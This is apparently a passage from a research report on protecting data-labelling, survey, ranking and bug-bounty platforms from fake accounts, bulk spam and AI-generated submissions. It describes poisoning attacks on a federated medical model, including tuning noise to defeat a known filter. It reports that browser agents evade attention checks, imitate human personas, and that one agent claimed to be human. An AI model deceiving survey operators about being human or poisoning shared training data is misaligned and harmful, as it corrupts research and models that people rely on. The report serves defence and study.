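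Eighteen million people is about 0.2% of the world's population, so a labelling platform that required an iris scan would turn away nearly everyone. Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea have also banned World or taken regulatory action against it. Several of these countries have many online workers, and Germany and South Korea are among the five countries where the company now wants to concentrate. Even if websites never see the scan, people have to trust the company that takes it, and they can't replace an iris after a leak as they could a password.

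Resale is a more basic problem for labelling, because the cryptography proves that a credential is valid but can't prove who is holding the phone. Matt Moynahan, who runs the security firm GetReal Security, criticises World for verifying people only once. He also describes a typical early user as someone who signed up for $40 in cryptocurrency. If people would lend their credentials for the same sum, the 450 accounts in the Arena example would cost $18,000, which is far more than $225 but still well within a company's means.

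World replies that its newer version lets a website confirm that the same verified human is present throughout a session, and that it can compare a caller's face with the enrolled one on video calls. These checks make lending less convenient because the owner has to stay available. But World also sells AgentKit, which lets AI agents act on behalf of verified humans. When an agent uses it, a valid proof of personhood shows only that a human is responsible for the agent. An operator who needs human judgement still doesn't know whether the human or the agent produced the answer.

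### The trade in verified accounts

Differences in pay between countries help explain the trade in labelling accounts. Scale's Outlier platform pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Europe or North America earns more than one registered in India or Kenya. To open an account, a contributor supplies a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. Once Outlier approves the account, its owner can hand it to someone else.

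Reporters for AlgorithmWatch entered this market under false names. When one of them offered to share a European account and pay 40% of its earnings, six people from Kenya responded. One of the six said a Canadian account owner already gave him 50%. He described himself as very experienced and believed accounts were suspended because other people submitted poor work. If he was telling the truth, a platform that judges only the quality of answers would be unlikely to notice him. All six said they could get around the location check, so an operator should not treat passing it as strong evidence of where someone is.

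In the same investigation, a seller asked the reporters for $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, so a buyer could recover the price in two hours of work. Access to an Indian account cost only $25. Sellers' claims are a poor measure of the market's size because some sellers swindle buyers. The reporters paid $100 in total, received no account, and were then asked for another $50. In another test, a man who claimed to prepare ten accounts a day started opening one with a reporter's Spanish phone number. The reporters stopped when Outlier requested a photo ID, so they did not find out whether it would have approved the account.

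Outlier does catch some of this. One man who managed a team of workers complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts, and he couldn't work out why. When AlgorithmWatch asked whether the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks, Outlier did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also looks for signs of fraud in their behaviour. The verification requirement is consistent with everything the reporters found, because an owner who lends out an account can still pass verification honestly.

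Business Insider found a much larger trade, counting at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake AI training accounts, as quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them, but sellers kept operating on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram. The leading training companies forbid reselling accounts. Scale AI removed 490 contractors in 2023, but a company can't tell from the number of people it catches how many it missed.

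The cause is the same in other industries, where platforms check a real person and then wrongly assume that the same person will show up for work. Fortune's *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts* (2025) describes accounts that let drivers skip the background check and the licence requirement. AlgorithmWatch also heard of couriers who lend accounts to friends without papers, sometimes for free. A stricter check at sign-up raises the price of a verified account, but it also makes the account more valuable to rent out.

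Even a careful video interview may assess someone who will never do the job, because organised groups can split these roles from the start. Fortune (2026) reports testimony at a United Nations meeting that North Korea's remote-job schemes use different specialists to write applications, sit interviews and do the work. AI software can also change an interviewee's accent as they speak.

North Korean operatives may have infiltrated Mercor, which recruits experts such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data. Reports of this from July 2026 are worth checking against the original April story, Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026). The headline treats the infiltration as a fact, but in the article several sources say only that employees suspected North Korean operatives of using stolen credentials to pass identity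 checks. The case is a plausible example of a known method, but weak evidence of how many such people worked at Mercor.

Forbes also reports that, according to former employees, a Mercor manager recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. No document check would have stopped this fraud, because both were real people with real names. Mercor's spokesperson said that the company recovered the money and that customers lost nothing. An operator that tightens its checks on contractors also needs a second person to approve what its own staff do.

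### An experiment with fake hospitals

Valid accounts can change hands, which raises the question of whether identity checks are worth having. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested this in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* for a different kind of contribution, updates to a shared model. In *federated learning*, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records and sends back only the changed parameters, called an update. A central computer combines the updates, so the records never leave the hospital. One attacker who poses as many hospitals can control the combined model.

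The researchers divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals and trained a small model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Training ran for 50 rounds, with 2, 5, 10 or 15 fake hospitals taking part from the tenth round on. The fakes made up between 17% and 60% of the participants. Some sent random numbers. Others trained on real records with the outcomes reversed, so their updates looked much like honest ones.

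The identity gate accepted updates only from hospitals with a credential from a trusted authority. The competing defences accepted everyone and judged the updates by their content. The researchers measured success with the AUC, the probability that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for fakes that trained on reversed outcomes:

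| Defence | AUC with 5 fakes (33%) | AUC with 10 fakes (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (average all updates) | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Take the median of each parameter | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Drop extreme values, then average | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Keep the update closest to its neighbours (Krum) | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Limit the size of each update | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Give less weight to similar updates (FoolsGold) | 0.893 | 0.892 |
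| Identity gate, then average | 0.872 | 0.873 |

Three of the content filters worked well when a third of the participants were fake, but produced models worse than guessing when half were. These filters look for updates that differ from the rest, which stops working once the fakes are as numerous as the honest hospitals. The results were similar for fakes that all sent the same random numbers. Taking the median gave an AUC of 0.892 when a third of participants were fake and 0.500 when half were.

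FoolsGold worked against identical fakes because it gives less weight to participants whose updates are suspiciously alike. It kept the AUC at 0.888 even when fakes made up 60% of the participants. But when each fake added enough random noise, the fakes resembled one another less than the honest hospitals did. FoolsGold then reduced the honest hospitals' weight, and the AUC fell to 0.464 with only five fakes. With less noise, FoolsGold still worked but the median failed, so an attacker who knows which filter is in use can choose the amount of noise that defeats it.

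The identity gate rejected all 15,785 submissions from fake contributors during training, so none of them could affect the model, which performed as well as it did with no attack. This protection depends on the authority being honest and careful, since a single corrupt official could approve any number of hospitals that don't exist.

The gate gave no protection against real hospitals that misbehaved. When the largest one reversed its own outcomes, the average AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.746, and when the two largest did so, it fell to 0.411. Taking the median of the admitted updates kept the AUC at or above 0.893 in both cases. Tertulino and colleagues therefore recommend using a gate and a content filter together, because the gate keeps fakes from becoming the majority, which the filter requires.

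Like the misbehaving hospitals, a labeller's rented account has a valid credential. The experiment suggests that a labelling company can tolerate a minority of rented accounts if it also compares their answers with other people's. But hospitals are much easier to certify, because they are few and governments already license them, while Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers. The researchers also simulated the ten hospitals from one hospital system's records and repeated each test only three to five times. The differences between the top rows and the gate at 50% are too large for the few repeats to matter, but the small differences between working defences may be chance.

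The researchers used a blockchain to record which contributors were admitted, so that no hospital had to trust another's list. This cost about $28 per round on Ethereum's main network, or 14 cents on a network built on top of it. They acknowledge that if everyone trusts the operator, ordinary digital certificates would keep out the same fakes for almost nothing. Most labelling companies run their own platform, so they have little reason to pay for the blockchain.

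### Costs to honest contributors

Identity checks create a store of documents and face images that criminals would want to steal. Mercor confirmed a data breach in spring 2026. The attack came through LiteLLM, an open-source project. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data. Lisa Gill filed a class action, *Gill v. Mercor.io Corporation*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 1 April, according to Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human* counted five lawsuits by contractors, who allege that Social Security numbers and addresses could have leaked.

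Meta paused its work with Mercor, and The Next Web's *A 23-year-old's AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* describes Meta as a customer Mercor lost because of the breach. Yet by July Mercor was telling investors that it could raise money at twice its previous valuation. Its contractors may face the risk of identity theft for much longer. That risk is a reason to delete identity documents soon after checking them, although an operator who deletes everything can't recognise a banned person who comes back. The operator could keep most of that ability by storing only a coded fingerprint of the document number, which would be much less useful to a thief than the document.

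Repeated checks during work are more intrusive. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. The complaints allege that Outlier repeatedly demands identity documents and face videos without explanation, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. They also allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

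Fraud prevention justifies some of these practices better than others. A face check helps to catch a rented account, but it's hard to see how sending workers' contact details to Facebook or TikTok, which noyb also alleges, would do so. Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* reports that Outlier's terms allow the company to keep identity data for up to two years after a worker's last contact and, on some projects, to take a screenshot about once a minute. The screenshots are limited to active sessions in which the worker has allowed screen sharing, but Outlier warns that they may include private messages.

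Pay can work against the checks. A researcher who studied Outlier told Reuters that it had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, or about one task every seven minutes without sleep. If the tasks take longer than that, nobody can earn the bonus alone, so it rewards people for sharing an account or using a chatbot.

Even a simple login changes who takes part. Arena's visitors tend to cast only a few votes each, and many would probably leave rather than register. Requiring payment has a stronger effect. Adler and colleagues point out that charging for accounts burdens poorer users most, while people running a profitable fraud can afford the fee.

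People who leave because of a login requirement may have different preferences from those who stay. Suppose 500 casual visitors and 500 regulars each cast one vote, and 60% of the casual visitors and 45% of the regulars prefer model A. Model A wins with 52.5%. If a login drives away 400 of the casual visitors and the remaining 100 are still 60% in favor of A, its share falls to 47.5% and model B wins, even though every vote was genuine. An operator can look for this effect by requiring a login from a random half of visitors and comparing the two sets of votes. A difference could also mean that the login stopped fake voters, so the operator needs to examine the missing votes before deciding which result to trust.

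## Making bulk submission expensive

Identity checks limit how many accounts an attacker can open, but someone who has rented a valid account can still submit as much as they like. An operator can respond by requiring contributors to spend money, computing power or time on each submission, or to risk a good record that took months to build. Honest contributors usually face the same requirement and often have less reason to accept it than an attacker, who will accept it as long as the attack is worth more than the total spent or risked.

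| Barrier | Who pays | Do honest contributors get the cost back? | How the attacker's cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Everyone, in time | No | In proportion to submissions |
| Computational puzzle at a fixed price | Everyone, in computing and waiting | No | In proportion to submissions, from a very low base |
| Computational puzzle whose price rises with demand | Everyone, and more during an attack | No | Roughly with the square of the number of new accounts |
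| Fee | Everyone, in money | No | In proportion to submissions |
| Refundable deposit | Everyone at first, then only those whose work fails review | Yes, for accepted work | In proportion to rejected submissions |
| Rate limit | Mainly the most productive contributors, through delay | No, though an operator can raise their limit | With the number of accounts needed |
| Loss of reputation | Anyone the operator catches, and newcomers with no record | Yes, if a good record earns privileges | With the number of accounts caught, if new ones are hard to get |
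| No reward | Everyone who would have earned it | No | It doesn't grow, because only the gain disappears |

### CAPTCHAs and fees

Suppose each CAPTCHA takes ten seconds and an attacker pays people $5 an hour to solve them. The simulated attack on Arena described earlier took 45,000 interactions, so solving a CAPTCHA for each would take 125 hours and cost $625. But the genuine voters in the same data cast about 1.67 million votes, and one CAPTCHA per vote would take them more than 4,600 hours. If a model can solve the CAPTCHAs, the attacker pays only to run the model, while genuine voters still spend the same amount of time.

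A fee doesn't have this weakness, because it isn't a task that software can solve. People have often suggested that Daniel Stenberg, who founded the free data-transfer tool curl, charge people to report security flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he objects that charging people in many countries is complicated, that disputed payments create more work, and that a fee would keep out some people who have found real flaws. He doesn't rule out a fee in the future.

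### Refundable deposits

A deposit answers part of the last objection, because people whose reports hold up get their money back. The contributor pays a deposit D with each submission and loses it if reviewers reject the work. If p is the chance of acceptance, R the reward and c the cost of producing the submission, then

expected profit per submission = pR − (1 − p)D − c.

According to *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), curl's programme paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw. Suppose a spammer can produce a report for $1, and reviewers accept one in 100. Without a deposit, each report earns 0.01 × $500 − $1, or $4 on average. A thousand reports bring in $4,000 and leave the reviewers with 990 worthless ones. Setting the profit to zero and solving for D gives

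D = (pR − c)/(1 − p) = $4/0.99, or about $4.04.

Any larger deposit makes the spam unprofitable.

An honest researcher whose reports succeed 30% of the time earns an average of $150 per report before costs. The same $4.04 deposit, lost on the 70% of reports that are rejected, reduces that by an average of $2.83. If the researcher's time is worth $50 per report, the average profit falls from $100 to about $97. Any five reports have a 17% chance of all being rejected, which would cost the researcher $20.20 in deposits. That is a small sum for a professional, but perhaps not for a student in a poor country, and anyone without an international bank card may be unable to pay the deposit.

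The right deposit depends heavily on the reward. If each accepted report earned $5,000, the same spammer would keep submitting unless the deposit was at least about $49. Apple offers up to $2 million for the most serious exploits, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). With that reward, a one-in-10,000 chance of success is worth $200, so the deposit would have to be about $199. An operator with a wide range of rewards could base the deposit on the severity the reporter claims, which would also discourage people from labelling every report critical.

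Better tools also raise the necessary deposit. If the spammer's acceptance rate rises to 15%, reports worth $500 remain profitable until the deposit reaches $87, which would cost the honest researcher $61 per report. But the operator may not want to deter a submitter with a 15% success rate. Deposits separate people by how often reviewers accept their work, so they work poorly when spammers and honest researchers have similar acceptance rates.

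The operator also has to decide what counts as failure. Many security reports describe a real bug that isn't a vulnerability, and keeping the deposit would punish people for useful work. Suppose the operator returns the deposit for such reports, and 20% of the spammer's reports qualify by luck. The spammer then loses the deposit only 79% of the time, and the break-even deposit rises from $4.04 to $5.06. This modest increase lets the operator treat honest mistakes more fairly. Whoever keeps the forfeited deposits profits from rejecting work, so contributors need a way to appeal.

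Deposits work much less well for surveys and routine labels, where most fabricated answers pass review. If a survey pays $1.50, a model can complete it for five cents, and the operator accepts 95% of the model's responses, the deposit has to exceed $27.50 to make the fraud unprofitable. Few people would put down that much to earn $1.50, and an honest respondent whom the operator wrongly rejects 2% of the time would lose an average of 55 cents per survey, over a third of the pay.

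The formula also assumes that the attacker wants the reward. Someone who wants to move a ranking isn't paid per vote, and a preference vote has no correct answer to check it against. If the operator kept a $4.04 deposit on each of the 696 votes in the Arena simulation, the attack would cost about $2,800 more, which a gambler with $50,000 at stake could easily afford. The operator would also have to identify the fabricated votes to keep their deposits, and if it could do that, it could delete the votes instead. If it couldn't, the attacker would get the deposits back.

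### Computational puzzles

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor introduced computational puzzles in 1992 to discourage junk email. The sender's computer does a small amount of work for each message, which is unnoticeable for one email but adds up over a million. Senders don't pay money, so the operator needs no payment system.

*Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2019) describes the standard puzzle design. It uses a hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, the puzzle might be to find an input whose output is below 0.001. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average, while checking the answer takes one calculation. Halving the threshold doubles the expected work.

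A puzzle of fixed difficulty is a weak barrier because computing is cheap. A one-minute puzzle for each of the 45,000 Arena interactions adds 750 hours of computing. If a rented processor costs five cents an hour, the attacker pays $37.50. Every honest visitor also has to wait a minute before each vote, even when nobody is attacking.

Gupta and colleagues therefore looked for a system that costs honest users little in quiet times and less than the attacker during a large attack. They measure cost in units of the easiest puzzle. J is the average rate at which honest accounts join, and T is the attacker's average spending on puzzles over the same unit of time. In their simpler algorithm, the total cost to honest users is O(J + T), so it can grow as fast as the attacker's spending. (The O means "at most some constant multiple of".) Their better algorithm, GMCom, reduces this to

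O(J + √(T(J + 1))).

When nobody attacks, T is zero and honest users' total cost is proportional to how many of them join. During an attack, their cost grows with the square root of the attacker's spending. For example, if one honest account joins per minute and we ignore the constant, the expression gives a total cost to honest users of about 142 units per minute when the attacker spends 10,000. If the attacker spends 100 times as much, a million units per minute, that total rises about tenfold, to about 1,415.

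The design in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) helps explain the square root. Their algorithm, Ergo, requires each new account to spend one unit, plus one more for every account that joined within the time one honest account normally takes to arrive. If that time is a minute and an attacker adds 100 accounts per minute, each newcomer spends about 100 units. The attacker therefore spends about 10,000 units per minute, while the one honest newcomer spends about 100. Adding ten times as many fake accounts multiplies the attacker's spending by 100 and the honest newcomer's by ten.

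Existing members also have to solve puzzles. Whenever arrivals and departures add up to one-eleventh of the membership, Ergo gives every account an easy puzzle at the same moment, so that one computer can't solve them in turn, and removes the accounts that don't answer in time. These purges take about 11 units of work per arrival, or 1,100 per minute in this example. Honest users therefore do up to about 1,200 units of work per minute, against the attacker's 10,000. In a smaller attack of ten accounts per minute, they would do about 120 against the attacker's 100, so they have the advantage only when the attack is large.

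In simulations based on data from several real networks, Ergo required up to 100 times less computing work from honest users than earlier puzzle defences. The 2019 paper also proves that no defence built on purges can improve on the square root by more than a constant factor. The guarantee has conditions that a labelling or voting site may not meet. The attacker must have no more than one-eighteenth of the computing power of all participants. If 1,000 honest people are connected with ordinary laptops, an attacker with about 60 similar laptops already exceeds that limit. Honest members also have to be online to answer each purge, but most Arena visitors cast a few votes and close the page.

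Sudden crowds of genuine users can also push up the price for one another, as when a developer releases a popular model and thousands of visitors arrive within an hour. Ergo's guarantee covers such surges but becomes weaker. If the rate of honest arrivals doubles from one period to the next, the upper limit on honest users' costs rises by a factor of 64.

Even when it works as intended, Ergo guarantees only that fewer than one in six accounts is fake, and that minority can cancel a 60–40 lead by voting as a bloc. Suppose each account casts one vote, and 500 of 833 genuine voters prefer model A. Adding 167 fake votes for model B, about one-sixth of the new total, produces a tie.

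Ergo can use challenges that require human labour instead of computation. Gupta and colleagues list CAPTCHAs as one option, so a site could show one CAPTCHA in quiet periods and several during a rush. The guarantee would fail if software could solve the CAPTCHAs easily.

### Removing the reward at curl

An operator who pays for reports can stop paying for them instead of charging submitters for failed reports. The curl project did this in January 2026, and Stenberg's detailed posts and emails document the reports it received before and after the change.

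curl started paying for confirmed vulnerabilities in April 2019 through HackerOne, a platform on which organisations receive security reports. A sponsor, the Internet Bug Bounty, later covered the payments. By October 2024 the project had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 of them, about 15%. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. The maintainers had been reading about seven reports for each real vulnerability, and now they were reading more than 20. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* describes a period of 16 hours in January 2026 in which seven reports arrived. Some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability.

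Stenberg blamed obvious "AI slop" and reports by people whom chatbots had misled in less obvious ways. He also wondered whether researchers had already found the easy flaws. He suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but HackerOne's figures give only mixed support. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no meaningful increase in reports over the same four quarters, so payment alone can't explain the increase at curl, though it may have been necessary.

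The payments ended on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. In his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that reports had gone down, although some slop had already arrived through GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, he wrote that the flow had "dried out substantially" by the end of the month. He couldn't tell whether this was because the payments had ended or because reporting had moved.

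GitHub lacked several features that help against bad reports. The maintainers couldn't publish invalid reports and mark them as invalid, label slop to count it, or write notes hidden from the reporter. On 1 March they returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and the reports resumed, though they differed from the earlier ones.

By April 2026, curl was receiving reports at about double the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem, even though almost every reporter now used AI. The improvement did not lighten the maintainers' work. In the time it took curl to receive 100 reports in 2025, fewer than five of them vulnerabilities, it received about 200 in spring 2026, about 30 of them vulnerabilities. The number of reports that weren't vulnerabilities therefore rose by more than three-quarters,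 to about 170, although more of these now described ordinary bugs.

The reports more likely improved because of better AI tools than because payments ended. In an informal poll on social media, maintainers of more than 25 other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. These projects were as different as Firefox and the Linux kernel, and they included Ruby, which HackerOne had listed among the projects that paid. Ending payments may still have kept away some people who would have used the new tools carelessly, but the curl data can't show how many.

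The data show that stopping payment doesn't keep volume down for long. By May, according to *The pressure* (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The maintainers closed the inbox for all of July so they could rest, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). This was a rate limit of zero for the best and worst reporters alike. In October, about ten reports a day arrived for several days in a row, according to *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026.

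curl then changed who does the checking. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, and it keeps only the more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explained that more than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, and that volunteers could help assess them in public. The cost falls on curl's users, because criminals can read about a flaw before there is a fix. The maintainers accept that risk for minor flaws. They can't simply ignore them, because a reporter can appeal and have another organisation issue a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability.

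The results so far are mixed. Eight reports arrived in one November week and none was a vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026. The public posts have also given newcomers more problems to work on, and curl merged code from a record number of people in 2026. But in his 5 December newsletter, Stenberg still described the number of reports as quite large and counted 19 CVEs waiting for the next release.

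Many reporters evidently want something other than a few hundred dollars. A CVE with their name on it helps a career, and a long list of findings advertises a security product. Anthropic sent curl 45 findings in one batch through a programme that scans important open-source software, about as many reports as curl used to receive in seven or eight months. The maintainers had confirmed five as vulnerabilities by *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026. The project had joined the programme willingly, and no change in bounty payments would have affected the batch.

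### Apple's cap on open reports

Apple kept its rewards and instead limited how many reports a researcher could have open at once. The Financial Times reported the cap in August 2026. Apple told the newspaper that AI-generated submissions were growing across the industry, and that researchers could "easily request an increase to that limit at any time", as quoted by 9to5Mac. A researcher who reaches the cap has to wait 30 days before filing again, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*.

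The newspaper learned of the cap from Bynario, an Italian security startup that had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible flaws in macOS in three weeks. One would let an attacker take full control of a Mac. Bynario couldn't report that flaw to Apple because it had reached the cap, after sending eight reports in 2025 and five in 2026. Its chief executive, Alfredo Pesoli, estimated that the flaw would sell for $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. He stands to benefit from a high estimate, but even a much lower price would give a less scrupulous finder a reason to sell to criminals. Apple contacted Bynario after the newspaper's enquiries and began reviewing its findings.

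Some coverage, including Sims's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, identifies one of the blocked reports as CVE-2026-43760, a flaw in macOS screen sharing. Digital Trends' *AI is finding Apple security flaws* treats that flaw as a separate discovery, which Apple had already fixed in macOS 26.6. The second account is more plausible, because Apple could hardly have fixed the flaw if its cap had blocked the report.

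A cap like this delays whoever has the most to report. If the limit were five and Apple took 30 days over each batch, a company with 50 findings would submit its last five after nine months. The cap wouldn't affect someone with one worthless report. A spammer with 50 could submit them all on the same day from ten accounts, if Apple failed to connect the accounts. A security company that reports under its own name can't do that, so the cap can be stricter for honest companies than for dishonest individuals.

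The option to request a higher limit is meant to solve this, but someone has to decide who gets one. If Apple grants every request, the cap has little effect, and if it investigates each one, it creates another queue of submissions to review. An automatic rule based on past reports would take less work. For instance, Apple could raise the limit for anyone whose earlier reports had led to a fix. Bynario would have qualified, because Apple had patched one of its 2025 findings that November.

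curl uses a cap on proposed code changes, which it lowered to two open proposals per contributor in October 2026. Stenberg wanted people to finish each change properly before they sent more, whether or not they used AI. A cap of two is easier to justify here than for security reports, since users are rarely in danger while an improvement waits. It didn't keep newcomers away, as the record number of contributors that year shows, although Stenberg attributes much of that growth to AI tools that gave people confidence.

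### Reputation

Rules based on past work make an account's record valuable, and a contributor who cheats can lose it. curl tried several deterrents before it ended its bounty, according to a talk reported by LWN, a Linux news site. The maintainers first asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. The maintainers also banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat but did not stop the reports.

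Shaming can also do more harm than the offence deserves. One person whom Stenberg ridiculed on social media said it had ruined their professional life. After a long conversation with them, Stenberg concluded that such offenders are often ordinary people whom AI has misled and who may learn from the experience. He still considers ridicule one of the better ways to convey the message. But ridicule hurts people most when they report under their real names, so spammers with throwaway accounts have little to fear from it.

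A ban deters a spammer only if the account is expensive or slow to replace. If a new account costs $1.37, the price of a Gmail account mentioned earlier, and has the same privileges as an old one, a ban after every junk report adds only $1.37 to the cost of each. That won't stop a spammer who earns $4 per report. If new accounts can have only one open report, and the limit rises to ten after three confirmed vulnerabilities, a banned spammer has to start again at one. A spammer with a 1% acceptance rate would need about 300 reports on average to earn the higher limit, even without another ban, while a researcher with a 30% acceptance rate would need about ten.

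This arrangement slows down honest newcomers, and the delay is worst when someone's first discovery is serious. The operator can reduce the harm by exempting the most serious claims from the limit, but spammers would soon label everything critical. To discourage that, the operator could require a deposit that reporters lose if an exempted claim proves false. A deposit suits this purpose better than it suits ordinary reports, because only people who want to skip the limit have to pay it.

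## Detecting machine-written and automated answers

An operator can keep a deposit or lower a contributor's standing only after noticing a problem with the work. Opinions and preferences have no correct answer to check against, so the operator has to examine the answer itself, how the contributor entered it, and the device and network for signs that a machine produced it.

Which signs are useful depends on how the contributor is using AI. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who ask a chatbot for help with some answers from *agents*, models that operate a web browser and can complete a whole survey once given a link. They say it is harder for an agent to keep an account on a survey company's panel for months with no human involved. Someone who pastes from ChatGPT still moves the mouse like a person, so checking mouse movement would miss them,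 and checking for pasted text may miss an agent because it may never paste anything.

### Attention checks and trick questions

A typical attention check is an instruction to select "strongly agree". In *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), Prolific compared seven detection methods on 125 of its participants and on five agents that each completed the same survey 25 times. Humans passed the attention checks 86% of the time and agents 68%. Excluding everyone who failed would have removed one human in seven and kept two-thirds of the agents' surveys.

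Westwood's survey-answering agent did better than the humans. It attempted 20 attention checks 300 times each and made ten errors, a pass rate of 99.8%. The published abstract, reprinted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), also gives the total of 6,000 attempts. A draft of the paper gives a larger figure, 43,800, which covers every question in the study.

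*The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found that the code behind a web page can reveal the answer these checks require, so an agent may pass without understanding the question. The study also tested a defence that removes those clues from the code. This should help less against agents that work from the image on the screen. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, complete a survey 100 times. One question included an option that was in the code but invisible on the page, and Operator never chose it.

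Consistency checks compare answers to two questions about the same fact, such as an age and later a year of birth. Operator's two answers about age matched in only 28% of runs when it had no instructions about whom to imitate, but in every run when the prompt described a particular person. In Prolific's test, consistency checks caught 30% of agents and wrongly flagged 15% of humans.

A *reverse shibboleth* is a task that a model can do but most people can't, such as writing a short program in Fortran. Operator wrote the program in all but three runs. Westwood's agent, which had instructions to imitate human limitations, declined 97.7% of these tasks. Reverse shibboleths therefore catch people who send an agent to a survey without such instructions.

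The most thorough independent comparison is *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the preprint mentioned earlier. The researchers gave 12 tests to 211 people who took the survey in person, to several kinds of agent, and to respondents on seven platforms. Five tests each caught more than 40% of ordinary commercial agents while flagging fewer than 2% of the people. One was a reverse shibboleth in several parts, and two were instructions in transparent text that only software would normally read. Over 16% of the people failed some of the other tests, so without the in-person group the researchers might have mistaken wrong answers to hard questions for evidence of AI.

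Hidden instructions did not work on the Operator agent in 2025, and screen readers may read them aloud to blind people. Anyone who uses hidden instructions to detect automated answers should therefore check any flag against another signal.

The simplest test is to ask respondents whether they used AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a survey about drones to 250 people on Prolific and MTurk, and in February 2026 to browser agents from three companies. Perplexity's agent disclosed that it was an AI in 27 of the 28 surveys it completed, and Claude's did so in 34 of 35, but Operator always answered that it was human, without being told to. On MTurk, 19 of 49 participants admitted using AI, while nobody on Prolific did. The question is easy to add, but researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether a "no" is honest.

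### Text classifiers and similarity

A text classifier estimates whether a model wrote a passage. Early general-purpose classifiers were poor. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) reports that GPTZero recognised six of ten summaries written by ChatGPT. OpenAI's classifier recognised only 26% of model-written texts.

Veselovsky and colleagues then trained a classifier for one task, summarising medical research abstracts. They had 128 summaries from a study published in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so they could be sure people had written them. They generated another 320 with ChatGPT, using the workers' instructions as the prompt. The classifier was right 99% of the time on summaries it hadn't been trained on, and 97% when the abstracts were new to it as well.

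An operator with an archive from before 2022 could do the same for a task that hasn't changed. But a classifier trained on one model's output may miss another's, and short answers give it little text to judge. Westwood's agent also adjusted its vocabulary and spelling to the education of the person it was imitating. Its least educated personas misspelled words more than three times as often as its college graduates.

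An operator can also compare answers with one another, because a model tends to answer the same question in similar ways. Xu and Malkin measured how similar in meaning pairs of answers to an open question were, with identical meanings scoring 1. Suspected model-written answers averaged 0.535 and the rest 0.347. The operator could collect several models' answers in advance and look for close matches, but would have to guess how contributors write their prompts. Comparing answers doesn't work for factual questions, where honest people should also agree.

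In the same survey, suspected model users answered two odd questions differently from other respondents. Asked whom they would invite to dinner, 16 of 46 suspected model users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 respondents. Asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected users gave some form of "sphere", while most of the others wrote "round" or "circle". However, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk and 145 of the other 153 came from Prolific, so differences between the two platforms' members may explain some of the gap. The researchers also had no independent proof of who had used a model.

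### Typing, pasting and pointer movement

A survey page can record when someone copies, pastes, presses a key or switches to another window. Pasting alone is weak evidence that an answer is machine-written. Nearly 31% of the responses in Xu and Malkin's main analysis involved some copying or pasting. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found it among 45% of participants in a pilot on Prolific.

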